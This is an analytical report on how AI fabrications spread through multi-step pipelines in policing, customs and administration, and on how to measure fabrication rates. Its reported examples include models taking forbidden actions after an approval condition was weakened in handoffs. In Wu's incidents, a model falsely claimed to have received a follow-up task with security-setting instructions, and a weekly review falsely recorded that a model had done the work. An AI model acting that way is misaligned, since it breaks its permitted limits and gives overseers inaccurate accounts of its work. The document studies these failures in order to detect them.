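The committee decided that Guildford had not deliberately misled it. It saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first told him or O'Hara about it. By 6 January, however, others in the force knew, and the committee thought both men should have been properly briefed. It found that Guildford had shown a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" after MPs specifically asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

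Guildford's three explanations also show how hard it can be to establish whether staff used AI. A Copilot answer pasted into a document looks the same as a sentence that an officer typed after reading a web page. If nobody records which tool they used, even an honest chief constable has to rely on what staff tell him. Banning the tool may make this harder, because an employee who has broken the rule has a reason to keep quiet. Guildford told Cooke's inspectors that the force had used no AI tools for the report, and they later learned about Copilot by interviewing another member of the force.

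### Similar faults in other public decisions

In other areas of policing and administration, a fabrication can enter at a different step, and a different person is best placed to notice it. The examples in this part are invented.

Suppose detectives use a generative model to sharpen a blurred shop-camera image of a thief. The model adds a plausible jaw and eyes that the camera never captured. Face recognition software then compares the sharpened face with a collection of photographs and returns a man who closely resembles it. The software worked correctly, but the features it matched were fabricated. If the software had picked the wrong man using the original image, the error would have been a misclassification.

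Comparing the sharpened image with the man's photograph would only make the detectives more confident, because the two look alike. To catch the error, they would need to check the original image or look for evidence that does not depend on his face, such as where he was at the time. A wrongful arrest can end within hours if he has a good alibi, but he may never learn that someone altered the picture.

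A model that drafts police reports from body camera audio might turn an officer's shout into a statement that the suspect reached for his waistband, which the audio alone cannot establish. The officer was present and can correct the draft, and the video may settle the question. But if she signs the report without reading it closely, she may use it months later to refresh her memory before a trial, and then repeat the invented movement as her own recollection. A prosecutor who compared her testimony with the report would not find the error, because the two would agree.

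Spending and personnel decisions can contain both misclassification and fabrication. Suppose an agency uses a language model to choose contracts for cancellation. If the model reads an accurate description of a maintenance contract for hospital equipment and labels it unnecessary, it has misclassified the contract. If it enters a price of $30 million for a contract worth $30,000, it has fabricated a reason to cancel. Officials can catch the false price by looking at the contract, but they need someone who knows what the equipment does to catch the wrong label. Similarly, a model that sorts recruits might copy a CV correctly but count work as a private security guard as police experience. An agency can move a recruit to the right training course fairly easily, but restoring a contract is harder once the supplier has dismissed its staff.

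### Why few such errors come to light

In the Birmingham case, the supporters who lost their chance to attend had no copy of the report against them, which became public because someone leaked it to the press. The Dutch police disputed parts of it when *The Sunday Times* asked them about it. Mann knew enough about football to recognise that the West Ham match was fictitious. Even then, tracing where the match came from took two parliamentary hearings and an inspectorate investigation that collected about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews.

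Few decisions receive that much attention. The Home Affairs Committee does not ordinarily examine individual forces' operational decisions, but it made an exception because of the public interest and the political consequences. An ordinary driver whom police stop more often because of an invented line in an intelligence file would have no comparable help, and he could not dispute the line because he would not know about it. Someone who benefits from a fabrication, such as a contractor whose invented record of good work wins a renewal, has little reason to complain.

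The known cases are therefore a minimum. Late discovery also limits what anyone can put right. In Birmingham, the main corrections all became public after the match, when it was too late to admit the fans.

| False statement | Point of entry | Point of discovery | What was still reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | Copilot search, then the written report | MPs' hearing, 1 December 2025 | The record, but not the ban |
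| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Unclear: the Dutch meeting, Copilot or both | Dutch police's denial, after the leak | The record, but not the ban |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | A police commander's estimate | Dutch police's own figures | The record, but not the ban |
| West Midlands Police do not use AI | Incorrect advice to the chief constable | The inspectorate's inquiry, January 2026 | The evidence to MPs, before they reported |

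## Mapping the pipeline and following a false claim through it

In Birmingham, inspectors had to work out afterwards how a football match that never took place had ended up in a police report. An organisation can do much of this work in advance by mapping what each step of its pipeline passes on, what information is lost along the way, and what actions a false claim could trigger.

### Drawing the map

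It is easiest to map a pipeline backwards from its final action. The person mapping it identifies which data triggered the search, payment or arrest, which step produced that data and what input that step used, and continues back to material that no model has touched, such as a scan or a recording. This reveals connections that a design diagram leaves out. In the case of the Chinese ship, no diagram of military reporting would have shown the analyst's second use of AI. For the same reason, tracing a few real items through the messages that passed between steps is better than relying on a description of what the steps should exchange.

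Each handoff gets an entry that records what the step passes on, what it drops, who or what uses the output next, and what action the output can trigger. Dropped information is the hardest to identify because the output doesn't show that anything is missing, so it helps to compare a step's input with its output. The details to look for are each claim's source, its original wording, the model's confidence in it, and any condition on its use, such as "do not act before a second source confirms this". The entry should cover people, later searches and any later documents that reuse the output, as the police's media messages did in Birmingham.

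The map also needs to mark where the pipeline stores a claim, merges it with others, or acts on it irreversibly. New readers can come across a stored claim months later, and merging can make one source look like several. After an irreversible action, correcting the claim is too late to help the people affected. In their survey, Xia and colleagues single out similar places: handoffs, points where a signal determines what the system does next, and points where the system stores something for later use.

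Logs of the messages between agents can show where a detail was lost. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests systems in which one agent, a model that plans and uses tools, delegates coding to another that sees only what the first one writes to it. It sorts failures over a required field name into three groups: the delegating agent never obtained the name, it had the name but never sent it, or it sent the name and the coding agent still got it wrong. The delegating agent had the name but never sent it in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). The true figure may be higher, because a name that arrived after the code was written counted as the coding agent's error.

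### The manifest pipeline on the map

| Step | Passes on | Drops | Next reader | Action it can trigger | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Cargo and quantities in fixed fields | The manifest's wording, legibility, the model's confidence | Summary model, later searches | None directly | Stored; **heavy loss** |
| Summary | A short text about each ship | The source of each statement, conflicts between sources, failed look-ups | Risk model | A high risk level | Merged; **heavy loss** |
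| Risk level | A level, with the summary attached | Reasons for the level, how close the case was | List software | A place on the inspection list | Decides what happens next |
| List | Ships to inspect | Everything about ships below high risk | Crews | A search of the ship | Irreversible once the crew has gone out |

Most information is lost at the first two handoffs. An entry such as "200 drums of a controlled solvent" is easy to check against the manifest, but the summary model receives only the record. Once the model has combined that record with port data and earlier voyages, a reader can no longer tell which document to check for the drums. The later handoffs lose less that would help find a fabrication, because an officer with the summary and its sources could work out for herself why the risk is high.

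Leaving information out of a handoff does not destroy it. The customs authority still has its manifests, so an officer can find the right one if the list gives its number. But in Birmingham, the notes of the meeting with the Dutch commanders were gone.

### From an invented cargo to a search

Suppose a manifest lists only furniture and the extraction step adds the 200 drums. The summary model calculates 40,000 litres, at 200 litres a drum. It also finds that the importer has never declared a chemical before, and it describes an unusually large first shipment of solvent by a company with no history in the trade. The risk model rates the ship as high-risk, the software lists it, and a crew goes out.

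Each step is applied to its input without checking it, because the step's task is to summarise or rate that input and it has nothing to compare it with. The true facts make the result worse, because a furniture importer has no history of declaring chemicals, and that looks suspicious next to the invented solvent.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes the same course of events in a four-model pipeline that analyses company accounts. The first model gives Boeing's annual costs as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The second calculates a rise of 8.3%, and the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The fourth has no source documents, so it can check only whether the text is consistent, and it approves the analysis as well structured.

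A program can compare the original figure with the company's filing. To check the percentage, it also needs the previous year's costs and the second model's method of calculation. The supply chain explanation is even harder to check, since disruptions may well have occurred without causing this rise. Singh and Pawar planted errors in such a pipeline, and a judge model (a generative model that assesses another's output) detected 72% of them in the first model's text but only 51% in the last model's.

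A false claim can grow as it moves through the pipeline, but *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) also lists softening, correction and replacement among the possible outcomes. For example, the summary model might leave out the solvent because the port recorded only furniture.

### Lost doubts and weakened conditions

Rewriting alone can make a claim sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to paraphrase, simplify or rewrite as news. One radiology report named a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation. Depending on the model and task, 12.5% to 75.3% of outputs changed how certain the text sounded, and most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

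Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but about 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

Another model judged the certainty of each pair of texts. People who did the same task agreed only weakly, so many individual cases are debatable. One of the five models, Llama 3.3, lowered certainty in the medical sentences more often than it raised it. Certainty changed much less often when the models worked on whole radiology findings, in 2–5% of the sentences compared.

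Reformatting a claim can make it sound more certain as well as hide its origin. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of the scientific sentences it paraphrased and 75% of those it rewrote as news. In the news versions, it used stock phrases such as "scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". The formatting step in the Chinese ship case may also have made the claim sound more certain.

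A condition can also remain in the text but no longer be treated as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, used invented office tasks in which some step had to come before an action, such as a security review before a document could be sent. One model correctly recognised this requirement, a second wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the full rules. When the handoff contained the condition unchanged, the third model never took the forbidden action.

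Repeated compression removed or weakened the condition in 97.2% of handoffs, and 31.9% of those runs ended in a forbidden action. Handoffs that left the matter to someone else weakened it less often (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). In one example, the text still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that could follow later. A program that only searched for the word "approval" would have missed the problem. Sun and colleagues therefore check for four separate parts: the order to stop, what has to happen first, who can decide, and what to do in the meantime. These parts belong in the map's column for dropped information.

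A pipeline can produce good results even when its handoffs are damaged. In another test, an added instruction to check authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs remained damaged. The next model to read those handoffs might not have the same instruction. The researchers chose handoffs that were likely to weaken a condition, so the percentages do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The ignored warnings reported in the Minab case are close to a real example.

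### Stored claims that seem to confirm themselves

The manifest pipeline produces 90 invented details a day that raise no flag. After a year, about 33,000 of them are in the records that the summary model searches for earlier voyages. If the extraction step invents a little solvent in March and more in June, the June summary may describe a second solvent shipment this year. An officer would see what looks like a pattern across two separate records, although both solvent entries are errors by the same model.

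*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 notes that long-running agents had written about past conversations and would later read as fact. It found no adequate support for about a fifth of them, even after a search of earlier parts of the conversation. One person had said she hoped to found a sports academy, and the agent wrote that she was building it. In a separate test, models rewrote their notes over several rounds. The share of notes that confused plans, possibilities and completed events rose from 16% to 78% with one model and from 12% to 93% with another. The set of notes also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

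Models made most of the judgements in this study too, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample. Liu and Zhao did not let an earlier note count as independent evidence for a new one drawn from the same conversation, which is a sensible rule for any map. When two records agree, a reviewer should trace both to their origins and count the origins. By this count, the Birmingham police documents that mentioned 500 to 600 Maccabi fans were a single source. The same rule applies when several agents discuss a question. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that they may repeat one unsupported claim until their agreement looks like evidence.

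However, a claim with a missing reference may still be true. Nearly half of the notes lacked adequate support in the passages they cited, but for about 60% of those, Liu and Zhao found the support elsewhere in the conversation. A pipeline that deleted every claim with an incomplete reference would lose a lot of true information.

### What happens to a confidence score

Some pipelines do pass on a measure of confidence, but its meaning can change on the way. Suppose the extraction model reads a smudged word as "solvent" with 60% confidence. The surrounding software uses one score per record, the average confidence across all 20 fields. If the other 19 fields each have 99% confidence, the record scores 97% and passes a 95% threshold. At the end of the month, managers read that average confidence is 97% and conclude that the pipeline gets 97% of manifests right.

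The calculations are correct, and the model may even be right about 60% of the words it gives that score. Xia and colleagues would call the managers' mistake object drift, which occurs when people or programs mistake uncertainty about one thing for uncertainty about another. They also describe semantic drift, in which a number's meaning changes after conversion, and role mismatch, in which a number meant for ranking or diagnosis is used to decide whether something goes ahead. The average might be a reasonable way to choose which records to look at first, but it is a poor test of whether a record is safe to use because it hides the one doubtful word.

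A signal can also change form usefully. In the survey's main example, an employee asks an assistant whether she can approve a laptop for a contractor, and the assistant finds policy documents that deal mostly with employees. The software records the poor coverage and can search again. If that does not help, the employee sees a warning that the policy seems incomplete and that a person should review the case. When many such cases occur, the organisation records that questions about contractors often need review. The signal's subject changes from one answer to the whole service, but is explicit in each version.

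To avoid drift, a map can record what each score measures, who uses it and for what decision. A range or a written reason would preserve more information than a single number, but the next program may have no field for it. Xia and colleagues reviewed existing research and found many studies of confidence inside models, but far fewer of what people and organisations do with it. They did not measure how often scores drift in working systems.

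### How a technical fault became a "platform crisis"

Sometimes the false claim begins as an ordinary software error. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and sends its owner messages and daily digests. Wu designed and operates the system, which had been in continuous use since March 2026. Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed no problem. These failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

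One nightly job had a model pick out points of interest from about 290 notes, and then had a model look for connections. A malformed character in text from the web interrupted the program while it was writing a request, so the next component received an incomplete request and returned an error. Because the program wrote its error messages to the same channel as its results, the job stored lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of points of interest. The model that looked for connections turned these lines into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the owner as a routine digest.

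Comparing the analysis with its input would have exposed the false claim immediately, because the input contained error messages and nothing about a crisis. Wu divides the causes into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the error and a concealer that hides it. The malformed character was the trigger, and the shared channel was the amplifier. Removing the character would have left the pipeline vulnerable to error messages with other causes. A three-character code change sent error messages to a separate channel, which kept them out of the input.

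The manifest pipeline could fail in much the same way. If the port register rejects a query with the words "access denied" and the software puts those words in the port history field, the summary may report that the port refused to let the ship in. The map should therefore list everything that can arrive through a channel, including error messages, empty replies and automatic alerts, as well as its intended content.

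| Class of failure | Incidents | Time unnoticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | A monitoring script failed on invalid text and stayed off for 7 days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Errors suppressed or stripped of their cause | 5 | Hours to days | An exhausted quota reached the owner only as "Bad Gateway" |
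| Fabrication | 4 | Hours to days, but weeks in one case | The "platform crisis" |
| Skipped operating steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Up to 60 days | A backup failed while the operating system blocked the tools meant to explain why |

Two other fabrications came from material in the wrong place. In the first case, the system had stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the owner asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model generated a false claim that it had received a follow-up task, along with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In the second, a model received a list of recent research papers as background and falsely announced a public release of the owner's software. The papers were real, but the input didn't explain how they related to the project.

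Wu counts a fourth incident as fabrication, although no model wrote the text. After a model call failed, a simple program filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had done the work. The definition used here excludes this incident, which leaves three fabrications among 22 incidents. Most of the others were familiar software failures, though a model can later make up a story based on an error message that no longer includes its cause.

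People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 tests and 827 further checks missed most of the failures. This partly reflects selection, since an error that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring.

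One system is enough to show that such a chain can produce a false report even when each step does what its designers intended, but not how common this is. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner, and a customs authority with 10,000 manifests a day has nobody who reads everything. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper without independent reviewers. The incident reports are public, so others can check the classification. The 22 incidents exclude any failures still hidden in June 2026, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

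## Measuring how often a step fabricates

The map of the manifest pipeline shows where an invented detail can go, but not how many details are invented. The 1% in the example is an assumption, and a real customs authority would have to measure its own rate. Before checking any outputs, it has to decide what to count, what to compare the outputs with and which ones to check.

### Units, references and samples

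The same errors can produce very different rates depending on whether they are counted per manifest, per field or per inspection-list entry. On a normal day, the extraction step invents a detail in 100 of 10,000 manifests, or 1%. If each record has 20 fields and each affected manifest has one invented detail, 100 of 200,000 fields are wrong, or 0.05%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 0.05% even though 10 of the 19 entries on the crews' inspection list, or 53%, are false.

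If each of *k* fields has the same independent chance *f* of containing an invention, the share of records with at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 20 fields and a 1% chance for each, 18% of records would contain an invention. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from conversations with patients, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error and another in which 26.3% of key clinical elements were wrong or missing. These rates could be equivalent, because if each note had four key elements, the second rate would also put an error in about 70% of notes by the same formula. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for models that describe videos, avoids confusing the two measures by reporting both the share of captions with an invented event and the share of events that are invented.

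Each step needs its own reference for checking its output. For the extraction step, this is the manifest rather than the ship's actual cargo, because otherwise a shipper's lie would count as the model's error. For the summary step, it is everything that step received, including the extracted record, so repeating an invented solvent from that record does not count as a new fabrication.

Reviewers also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations with an AI assistant that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one reviewer had missed a real defect. A single reviewer's count is therefore likely to be too low, and having two people check part of the sample shows roughly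 by how much.

The sample has to be a random selection of the pipeline's own outputs, because an average rate can hide large differences between kinds of input. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 manifests are handwritten and the rest are printed, and the extraction step invents a detail in 50 manifests of each kind. It fabricates in 10% of handwritten manifests and about 0.5% of printed ones, or 1% overall. A test set of clean printed manifests would therefore give about half the true rate. Instead of drawing one sample from all the manifests, the authority could check 150 of each kind and weight the handwritten result by 5% and the printed result by 95%.

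### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports a field trial in which an LLM summarised asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week phases in 2024, 60 and then 45 decision-makers used the summaries, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and withdrew the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete.

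The 9% includes summaries that only left something out, so it is not a fabrication rate. The evaluation does not give the number of summaries checked, but decision-makers in the test group logged 334 cases. If those cases were the 91% that passed, the specialists rejected about 33 of 367 summaries, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well) would be about 6% to 12%.

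The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the finding can't support using the tool without that check. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by the campaign group Open Rights Group, points out that it is not known how the errors vary by nationality, language and complexity of the case. An overall error rate of 9% could be 5% for one language and 30% for another.

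### Transcripts of silence

OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1% of transcripts in 2024, and roughly 38% of those cases involved potentially harmful or misleading statements.

The rate is much higher when there is no speech to transcribe. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced words or numbers in 40.3% of 301,317 runs on sounds without speech. This measurement is unusually clean because the correct transcript is empty, so any text is a fabrication.

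Both figures can be right for the same system. If a police force transcribes radio clips and one in ten contains only noise, the two rates combine to an overall fabrication rate of about 5%, which rises to about 21% if half the clips contain only noise. The force would need to know its own share of noise-only clips before either published figure was of much use.

The errors also affect some speakers more than others. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes higher rates for people who pause longer, which is a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. A sample with few such speakers would miss many of the errors.

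### Descriptions of surveillance video

Vision-language models take images as well as text and answer in text. Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, asked four such models whether single frames of surveillance video showed a particular crime, such as a fight. The researchers labelled 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos by hand and found no recognisable sign of the crime in 3,567. They also ran the models on 50 ordinary videos, asking about all 13 crimes in the study.

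| Model | False "yes" on frames from crime videos | "Yes" on frames from ordinary videos | Visible crimes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.4% | 0.07% | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.8% | 1.4% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 55.0% | 17.1% | 78% |
| InstructBLIP | 82.0% | 41.9% | 95% |

The models that recognised the most crimes also reported the most crimes that weren't there. Qwen2.5-VL reported the fewest, but it missed the crime in three quarters of the frames where a person could recognise it. A camera sampled once a second produces 86,400 frames a day, so even a 0.07% rate of false answers would produce about 60 a day for each question asked, before any filtering.

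All four are small open models of about 7 billion parameters, so the figures do not apply to the best commercial systems of 2026. A wrong "yes" is also closer to a misclassification than to an invented story, and a model has more room to invent when it writes free descriptions. According to Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025), owners of Google's home cameras reported in October 2025 that they had received descriptions of people who did not exist, including a "Michael" who took out the rubbish, but those reports do not show how often this happens.

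Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, tested a two-step pipeline. A vision-language model described a video, and a separate program used only the description to decide whether the video showed a fight. The false positive rate ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%, depending on the model. The study does not separate errors caused by descriptions that invented a fight from wrong decisions about accurate descriptions, so these rates apply to the whole pipeline and do not show how often the first step fabricates.

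### Why a published rate does not transfer

Both video studies tested Qwen2.5-VL. Benschop and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 24.5%, while Cavasin and colleagues measured 6.4% or 0.07%, depending on the footage. The studies used different videos, questions and units, so these figures don't contradict each other, but a police force could not tell which of them, if any, would apply to its own cameras.

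Researchers sometimes borrow hallucination rates measured on other tasks. *GLaVE-Cap* (2025) presents a system that writes detailed video captions in several steps, most of which only summarise text. The paper cites a public leaderboard's hallucination rates of 1.5% and 4.3% for its two language models as evidence that the summarising steps are reliable. But the leaderboard did not test the models on partial captions of video frames, which may already contain errors. The researchers also tested their complete system on videos for invented details, which is better evidence.

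Similar problems affect older surveillance software that generates no text. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built simple detectors that learn what normal footage looks like and flag anything unusual. Their average AUC, the probability of ranking an unusual frame above a normal one, was 0.704 when training and test footage came from the same dataset and 0.499, about chance, when they came from different ones. The features that did best on familiar footage lost the most on new footage. Rashidi deliberately kept the detectors simple, and better ones may transfer better, but a good score on footage from other cameras is still weak evidence of how a detector will perform where it is deployed.

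Published rates are still useful for planning. If similar tasks show fabrication rates between 1% and 10%, a first sample of 300 outputs should contain roughly 3 to 30 fabrications, enough for the authority to see which end of the range its own rate is near.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no fabrication. If the true rate is θ, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − θ)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

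(1 − θ)^*n* = 0.05, so θ ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below 0.01% requires 30,000 clean outputs, or three full days of manifests. At two minutes per manifest, the smaller sample takes 10 hours to check and the larger one takes 1,000.

Finding a few fabrications raises the bound, and the authority then needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

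| Fabrications found | 95% upper bound | Sample needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | about 775 |

The authority should choose the sample size in advance. If a step fabricates in 1% of its outputs, about one in 20 samples of 300 outputs will contain no fabrications, so a team that discards samples with fabrications and draws new ones will eventually get a sample without any.

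The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every fabrication. If they catch only 80%, the bound becomes 3/(0.8 × *n*), so 300 outputs with no detected fabrications support a bound of 1.25%. The bound also assumes that outputs are independent. One badly scanned manifest may lead to several invented fields, so 300 manifests with 20 fields each provide less evidence than 6,000 independent checks. The same applies to the 5,909 video frames, which came from only 65 videos.

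Random samples are a poor way to study rare but serious errors. Only 10 manifests a day contain an invention that would raise a flag, so a random sample of 300 would include 0.3 of them on average. The authority could find all 10 in under an hour by checking the 19 entries on the inspection list, but it would miss the other 90 inventions, so it needs the random sample as well.

### Correcting a judge model's count

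A judge model can check all 10,000 records, but its raw count is misleading when fabrications are rare. Suppose it flags 80% of the records that contain a fabrication (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of the clean ones (its specificity).

| Records | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fabrication | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

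The judge flags 3.77% of the records, almost four times the true rate, and most of the flagged records are clean. The flagged share is a mixture of correct and false flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models:

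true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the manifests, this is (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0077 / 0.77, or 1%.

The answer is exact only because the example assumes that both properties of the judge are known. A real authority has to estimate them from records that people have checked, and a small error in the specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. With a specificity of 98%, the same 377 flags would imply a true rate of 2.3%. With 96%, the corrected rate would be negative, because the expected false flags alone would exceed the total. An error in the sensitivity has less effect, since any value from 70% to 90% gives a corrected rate between 0.9% and 1.1%.

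*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. Its judge was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). But three errors among 94 pairs are compatible with a false-flag rate of about 1% to 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and randomly varied sensitivity and specificity, then took the middle 95% of the results. When the judge flagged less than 3.2% of pairs, they set the corrected rate to zero. If fabrications were measured this way, a zero would mean only that their rate could not be distinguished from the judge's false flags.

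Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. They count correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity change places when one counts fabrications. With θ for the true rate, *p* for the flagged share, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it becomes:

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

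*n* is the number of records the judge has assessed, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of clean and fabricated records used to test the judge. Suppose people test it on 1,000 clean records and 100 fabricated ones, close to the ratio that Lee and colleagues recommend for such figures. The estimate is then 1% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.4%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so running the judge on more records would barely reduce it.

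If people instead checked 1,100 random manifests and ignored the judge, the margin would be only about 0.6 points. A mediocre judge therefore makes the estimate worse when fabrications are rare. By the criterion in the same paper, this judge would need a specificity above about 99.5% to beat human checking alone. None of seven judge models met the criterion in the researchers' tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

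The instability arises because the denominator approaches zero as the judge's verdicts get closer to random guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes a method, PPI++, that starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust it. If the judge flags 5% of the sample that people checked but 3.77% of all records, the sample probably has a higher share of fabrications by chance, so PPI++ lowers the estimate slightly. In the manifest example, this would narrow the margin by less than a tenth. Lee and colleagues warn that related methods become biased if fabrications are more or less common in the checked sample than in the full stream.

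The correction formula cannot recover the true fabrication rate when a check flags nothing, because it then gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. In 100 conversations with the ordering assistant, the automatic check reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, not all of them fabrications. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software that passed or failed conversations never read the notes. An authority therefore has to test the whole check as installed, including what happens after the judge model notes a problem. Zhang and colleagues work for the company Lumivate and studied a single system with generated test conversations, so their percentages may not hold elsewhere.

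### Measuring while the pipeline runs

A rate measured before launch gradually goes out of date. The Home Office evaluation recommends continuous monitoring in the early stages of any wider use of its tools. A pipeline that acts without review needs continuous monitoring for as long as it runs.

The most important routine is a random audit of outputs that nothing has flagged. In the manifest example, people could check all 377 flagged records and find the 80 fabrications without estimating the judge's specificity. The other 20 fabrications are among the 9,623 records the judge passed. A random sample of 300 of these would more likely than not contain no fabrications, and the resulting upper bound of 1% on the fabrication rate would still allow 96 missed fabrications a day. After 30 days of such samples, people would have checked 9,000 records and found about 19 fabrications, enough to estimate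 the number missed at about 20 a day, give or take nine.

The choice of auditor affects the result. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited random notes that an AI tool had drafted from their own consultations. Unlike an outsider without the recording, they know what the patient said, but a busy doctor may accept a plausible sentence about a visit he barely remembers. Recording how serious each error is also helps. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed 356 of 7,545 notes and rated any errors from 0 to 5 by the harm they could do if left uncorrected. On such a scale, an invented solvent would rank far above an invented container colour.

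Planted test items have known answers, so the authority can use them to test both the step and its checkers. It could add manifests without a cargo weight to the daily stream and count how often the extraction step supplies one. It could also give the judge 100 records with invented cargo. If the judge flags 80, its sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%. For a transcription step, the test item can be a few minutes of recorded silence. The software has to remove planted items before they cause a crew to be sent to a ship or enter the permanent records. Planted fabrications may also be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the test will overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

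Any change of model, prompt or input, even a seemingly minor one, calls for a new measurement. Benschop and colleagues found that blurring faces to protect privacy raised one model's false positive rate from 20.5% to 31%, while replacing faces with artificial ones cut another model's rate from 8.5% to 3%. Cavasin and colleagues found that one of three wordings of the same question made LLaVA-1.5 answer "uncertain" on 80% of frames. A judge may also need retesting, because a new model's fabrications may be harder for it to detect than the old one's.

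Small samples can easily miss an increase in the fabrication rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1% to 2%, the authority would have to check about 2,300 manifests before an update and another 2,300 after it. It can save much of this work by running the old and new versions on the same manifests and checking only the records that differ, since identical records cannot affect the difference between the two rates. This comparison does not reveal fabrications that both versions share, so the random audits have to continue.

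## Measuring how fabrications spread from step to step

Even if an authority knows how often each step fabricates, it still doesn't know how many fabrications reach the final decision. The simplest model applies the formula for the fields of a record to the steps of a pipeline. If every step introduces an error with the same probability *p*, the share of *n*-step runs with at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

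If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, 4.9% of five-step runs and 39.5% of fifty-step runs will contain at least one. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that no later step removes them and that they all do equal harm, but none of these assumptions holds in most real pipelines.

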